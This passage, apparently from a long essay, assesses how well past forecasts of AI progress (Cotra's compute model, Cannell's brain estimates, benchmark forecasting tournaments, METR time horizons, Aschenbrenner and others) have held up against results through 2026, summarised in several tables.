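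Cotra had based her rate for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on the many problems that transformative AI might pose. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the simple improvements have already been made. Her adjustment was therefore in the wrong direction, but even the unadjusted rate would have been much too low.

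She had said that this was the part of the model she had studied least. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that using single fixed values for such rates made the model overconfident. This was a good objection, because a range of rates wide enough to include threefold growth would have shown how much the date depended on them.

Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and because Crox got 2030 when he put the new growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model. But current forecasts may be wrong too, and only the original growth rate estimate has proved wrong so far.

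In 2020 Cotra estimated that it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. GPT-4's training used about that much, but didn't include the hour-long lessons that her estimate assumed. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, as Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She thinks that is close to a ten-year-old's time.

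But *Pokémon* is an old game, and models may have been trained on the many guides to it. Cotra therefore also chose *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer game with less written about it to memorise. In one project, agents with software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 runs two levels higher. By her own standard, she judged that the agents had not matched a top player with 50 hours of practice.

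### Cannell's window

Cannell expected machines to match people between 2026 and 2032, once training runs reached about 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers passed that level in 2023, and by Epoch AI's estimate Grok 4 used 50 times as much. This does not refute his forecast, because he allowed for an uncertainty of about an order of magnitude in his figure for the brain and for some time for researchers to find the right design. He thought compute would hardly be an obstacle for projects that used several orders of magnitude more than the brain. Runs of 10²⁸ FLOP that did not produce general intelligence would therefore be strong evidence against his rule.

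His forecast of human-level language or vision around 2024, give or take three years, can now be partly tested. On Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, so the language part has come true by that measure. GPT-5 got only 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, but the forecast period for vision runs through 2027.

### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind for four benchmarks. The best score on one of the benchmarks, MATH, was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to reach 21 per cent in June 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they predicted such fast progress. The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022.

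| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Google published Minerva's MATH result on the day the forecasts closed, so a rise that the forecasters had expected to take four years took less than one. Both language results fell outside their 90 per cent ranges. The prizes were small, but higher pay might not have made the forecasts much more accurate. Steinhardt had separately paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, and Minerva's score was already near the top quarter of that group's range.

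Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that accuracy reached 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, both well inside his ranges. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, with a median of 72.5 per cent.

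His reasons for the MATH forecast also held up fairly well. He attributed 11 points of a gain of about 18 to GPT-4's greater size, longer training and better balance of data and parameters. Another 8 probably came from fine-tuning the model on its own step-by-step solutions, and he subtracted one for a smaller amount of mathematical text. So even a good forecast from the trend in scores depended on more than scale. MATH scores were also much easier to forecast after Minerva than before it.

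In 2022, a larger group of 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting) made forecasts in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters each assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
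| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is only partial support for trend extrapolation, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

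By the end of 2024, forecasters who followed AI closely had become much better at predicting what the next models could do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores a year ahead. The next table also includes Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
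|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for RE-Bench and Cybench were too low. They had warned that this might happen because the forecasts left out longer reasoning. Their best guess was that AI agents would match experts on RE-Bench in December 2026, but agents did so about a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the forecast assumed a simple set-up and the result covers only five of the seven tasks.

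Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80 per cent. OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84 per cent, which makes faulty questions a more likely explanation.

The survey's forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training. However, OpenAI decides the rating itself and can raise it as a precaution.

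### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the change in what developers scale

Up to GPT-4, the training compute and ability of OpenAI's main models rose together, so forecasters could use either to predict the other. That pattern ended with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, came closest to testing the effect of scale alone, because OpenAI increased the training compute without training the model to reason at length before answering. GPT-5, released that August, was trained to reason this way, but Epoch AI judged that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

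Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 set a new record on it, so GPT-4.5 must have scored lower. A forecaster who ranked the two models only by training compute would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

Users who found GPT-4.5 only a little better may have been seeing roughly what the scaling curve implied. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the corrected formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with 20 tokens per parameter, predicts a fall in loss from 1.90 to 1.87 nats. The predicted fall from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about four times as large, from 2.01 to 1.90. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4.5's loss nor its compute, so outsiders can't check.

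GPT-5's extra training was mostly reinforcement learning. In this method, a developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and has it write many attempts. The training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The trained model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, where it can try a method, correct a mistake and start again.

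Developers can therefore increase three kinds of computation, and the scaling laws for loss describe only the first:

- training the model to predict text
- reinforcement learning on problems
- computation while the model answers

The developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. Adding 10,000 tokens of reasoning to a 100-token answer makes the answer about 100 times as expensive.

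In March 2024, Altman expected the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to equal the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (Fortune, 2024). When GPT-5 launched, users called it boring and worse than the model before it, according to Gizmodo's *As people ridicule GPT-5, Sam Altman says OpenAI will need trillions*. But they were comparing it with models only months old. On the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 57 and GPT-4 scored 27. Altman's forecast could not have been clearly proved wrong, because he named no measure of the gap and his company chose which model to call GPT-5.

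### Measures that continued to rise

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than benchmark scores. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 142.3 |
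| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that models' time horizons have doubled every 196 days on average since 2019. At that pace, GPT-5 would have had a horizon of about 78 minutes, little more than a third of the actual figure. The same report gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about four months.

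In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026), so they can't establish whether the doubling has continued. The estimates also use a 50 per cent success rate, which is far too low for an employer to leave a model to work unsupervised.

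Epoch AI's index avoids that ceiling by drawing on many tests, but a point on it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work, and scores shift slightly between editions. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. It rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the same pace.

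Trend forecasts worked reasonably well when they extended scores over time, and their errors were usually underestimates. Extending scores over training compute would have failed for GPT-5. Alexander sees the move to longer reasoning in 2024 as a bend in the trend, too small to upset a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. One critic of Cotra's report replies that Yudkowsky had warned about exactly this kind of change. A commenter who partly defends Cotra thinks longer reasoning gave about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that the cost of long answers will limit any repeat.

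Alexander is probably right about the size of the effect on Cotra's date. But the critic's point matters more for predicting the next model, because two years is about the time between major models.

In 2024, before OpenAI released o1, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would gain a great deal from thinking for longer and would turn from chatbots into agents. Both have happened. His growth estimates have also held up. He expected compute and algorithmic improvements to contribute half an order of magnitude each per year. Grok 4 used 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 after a little over two years, slightly more than he predicted, and Epoch AI puts the gain from algorithms at threefold a year, which is almost exactly half an order of magnitude.

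His main forecast, that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027, is still unresolved. Models score above the expert level on RE-Bench, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks come with clear feedback and rarely run in parallel, unlike research on real systems with millions of lines of code.

In January 2026, Cotra tried to forecast AI's performance on tasks that look less like benchmarks. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20 per cent chance. Her verdicts as of 13 August are on Planned Obsolescence.

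| Field | Task at 80% | Verdict | Task at 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | finish *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | not yet |
| Organising | plan a child's birthday party | unclear | plan a wedding for 100 guests | far from done |
| Video | a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | close | a ten-minute film of festival standard | not yet |
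| Designing games | a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | a ten-hour game as good as the best of its kind | not yet |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | done | write a paper fit for a top journal | in spirit |

She estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Two AI models did much of the scoring with her, though she overruled them in places. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The contrast between mathematics and the wedding fits that warning, because a program can check a proof, but a wedding depends on caterers who may not answer and guests who may change their minds.

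### Limits that models have passed

nostalgebraist expected in 2021 that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later several got full marks. During the summer of 2026, AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples that a program had verified. As a forecast about later models, this one has failed.

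The forecast may still be partly right about scale. The successful models were large, but they were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. This training closely resembles the test that nostalgebraist wanted. The large gains from it support the claim that prompts had understated what models could do, but not the conclusion that there was little reasoning to draw out.

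In reply, janus had predicted that a model would be too unreliable for techniques that build on its output, and that a model ten times as large might suddenly be reliable enough. That is a fair description of what happened with long reasoning, but janus gave no date or model size. The prediction that GPT-4 would still bring Dumbledore back from the dead, "a little less often", was even safer, because one such story in a million would have confirmed it.

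LeCun's argument that errors accumulate has fared badly for a related reason. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps to finish *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. If any wrong step had ended the run, the model would have needed to make fewer than one error in 160,000 steps to have an even chance of finishing. Players can recover from most mistakes in that game, and the model evidently did. His broader claim, that a system needs a model of the world to plan in unfamiliar situations and learn physical skills quickly, remains open.

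Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4. GPT-4's loss stayed on OpenAI's predicted curve, and language models' abilities have kept rising since. He could reply that reinforcement learning changed the method.

When Cotra posted that AI had met her standard for a publishable mathematics paper, several people objected that models still could not explain their results well enough. OpenAI has since released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026), many with proofs that software can check. The release weakens the objection, although OpenAI warns that results without such proofs may contain errors, and leading journals have not had time to judge the manuscripts.

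### Limits that remain

Continual learning is the clearest remaining limit. Solving a problem over many hours, with notes, does not show that a model will keep the skill next month. Douglas forecast a satisfying solution in 2026, which has less than three months left, but he did not define "satisfying". Byrnes claimed that no language model will, without help, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. None has done so yet, but his claim has no end date, so it can't be confirmed.

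The other remaining doubts are about long projects involving many people, and about learning an unfamiliar skill from as little practice as a person needs. The unfinished tasks on Cotra's list are weak evidence for these doubts because they reflect the state of products in one month of 2026. Minerva's jump on MATH is a good reason not to treat a low score as a lasting limit.

### The forecasts together

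| Made | Forecaster | Basis | Prediction | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | brain's computing power | human-level machines around 2028 | open |
| 2020 | Cotra | brain anchors and growth of compute | 3.6-fold yearly growth; median date about 2050 | growth far too low; date open |
| 2020 | Branwen | curves of test scores | WinoGrande mastered by 10 trillion parameters | cannot be scored |
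| 2021 | bloggers and Twitter users | hardware news and synapse count | GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters | false, according to Altman |
| 2021 | nostalgebraist | training objective and reading samples | weak abstract reasoning in larger models | false, though not from size alone |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | doubts about the design | GPT design stalls at about GPT-4 | no sign of it |
| 2021 | Hypermind | forecasters' judgement | 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU in 2022 | both far too low |
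| 2022 | Steinhardt | trends and likely sources of gains | ranges for MATH and MMLU in 2023 | both right |
| 2022 | Cannell | lifetime compute of brains | human-level AI between 2026 and 2032 | compute passed; date open |
| 2022 | superforecasters | general forecasting skill | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold in 2025 | it happened |
| from 2023 | LeCun | accumulation of errors | long answers nearly always go wrong | false where models can recover |
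| 2024 | Altman | not stated | GPT-5 improves as much as GPT-4 did | too vague to score |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | growth of effective compute | AI researcher's work by 2027 | growth on track; ability open |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | mostly trends and judgement | five benchmark scores for 2025 | two almost exact, two too low, one too high |
| 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | release dates and general ability | three benchmark scores for January 2026 | two too low, one too high |
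| 2026 | Cotra | judgement | ten tasks, five likely and five unlikely | ahead of forecast overall |

Finnveden's curves and OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-4, both of which did well, would strengthen the record for trends on known tests.

The table is not a fair sample of what people predicted. It includes the parameter rumour because it spread and Aschenbrenner's essay because it was influential, while thousands of duller forecasts have been forgotten. Forecasts without a deadline add another bias. Events can disprove a claim that models will never do something but can't confirm it, and the reverse is true of a claim that they eventually will. As models improve, the sceptics' record on such claims will therefore keep getting worse, however sensible their reasons were.

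Fixing the questions in advance avoids much of this. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 111 questions commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. But questions with short deadlines and agreed measures tend to resolve first, which favours benchmark scores over broad abilities.

Most of the 421 people in the survey for 2025 came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as the rest, so that belief probably doesn't explain the group's success.

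In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the early questions was likewise almost unrelated to their views on long-run risks. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers so far, and the Forecasting Research Institute expects the next group of answers in 2030.
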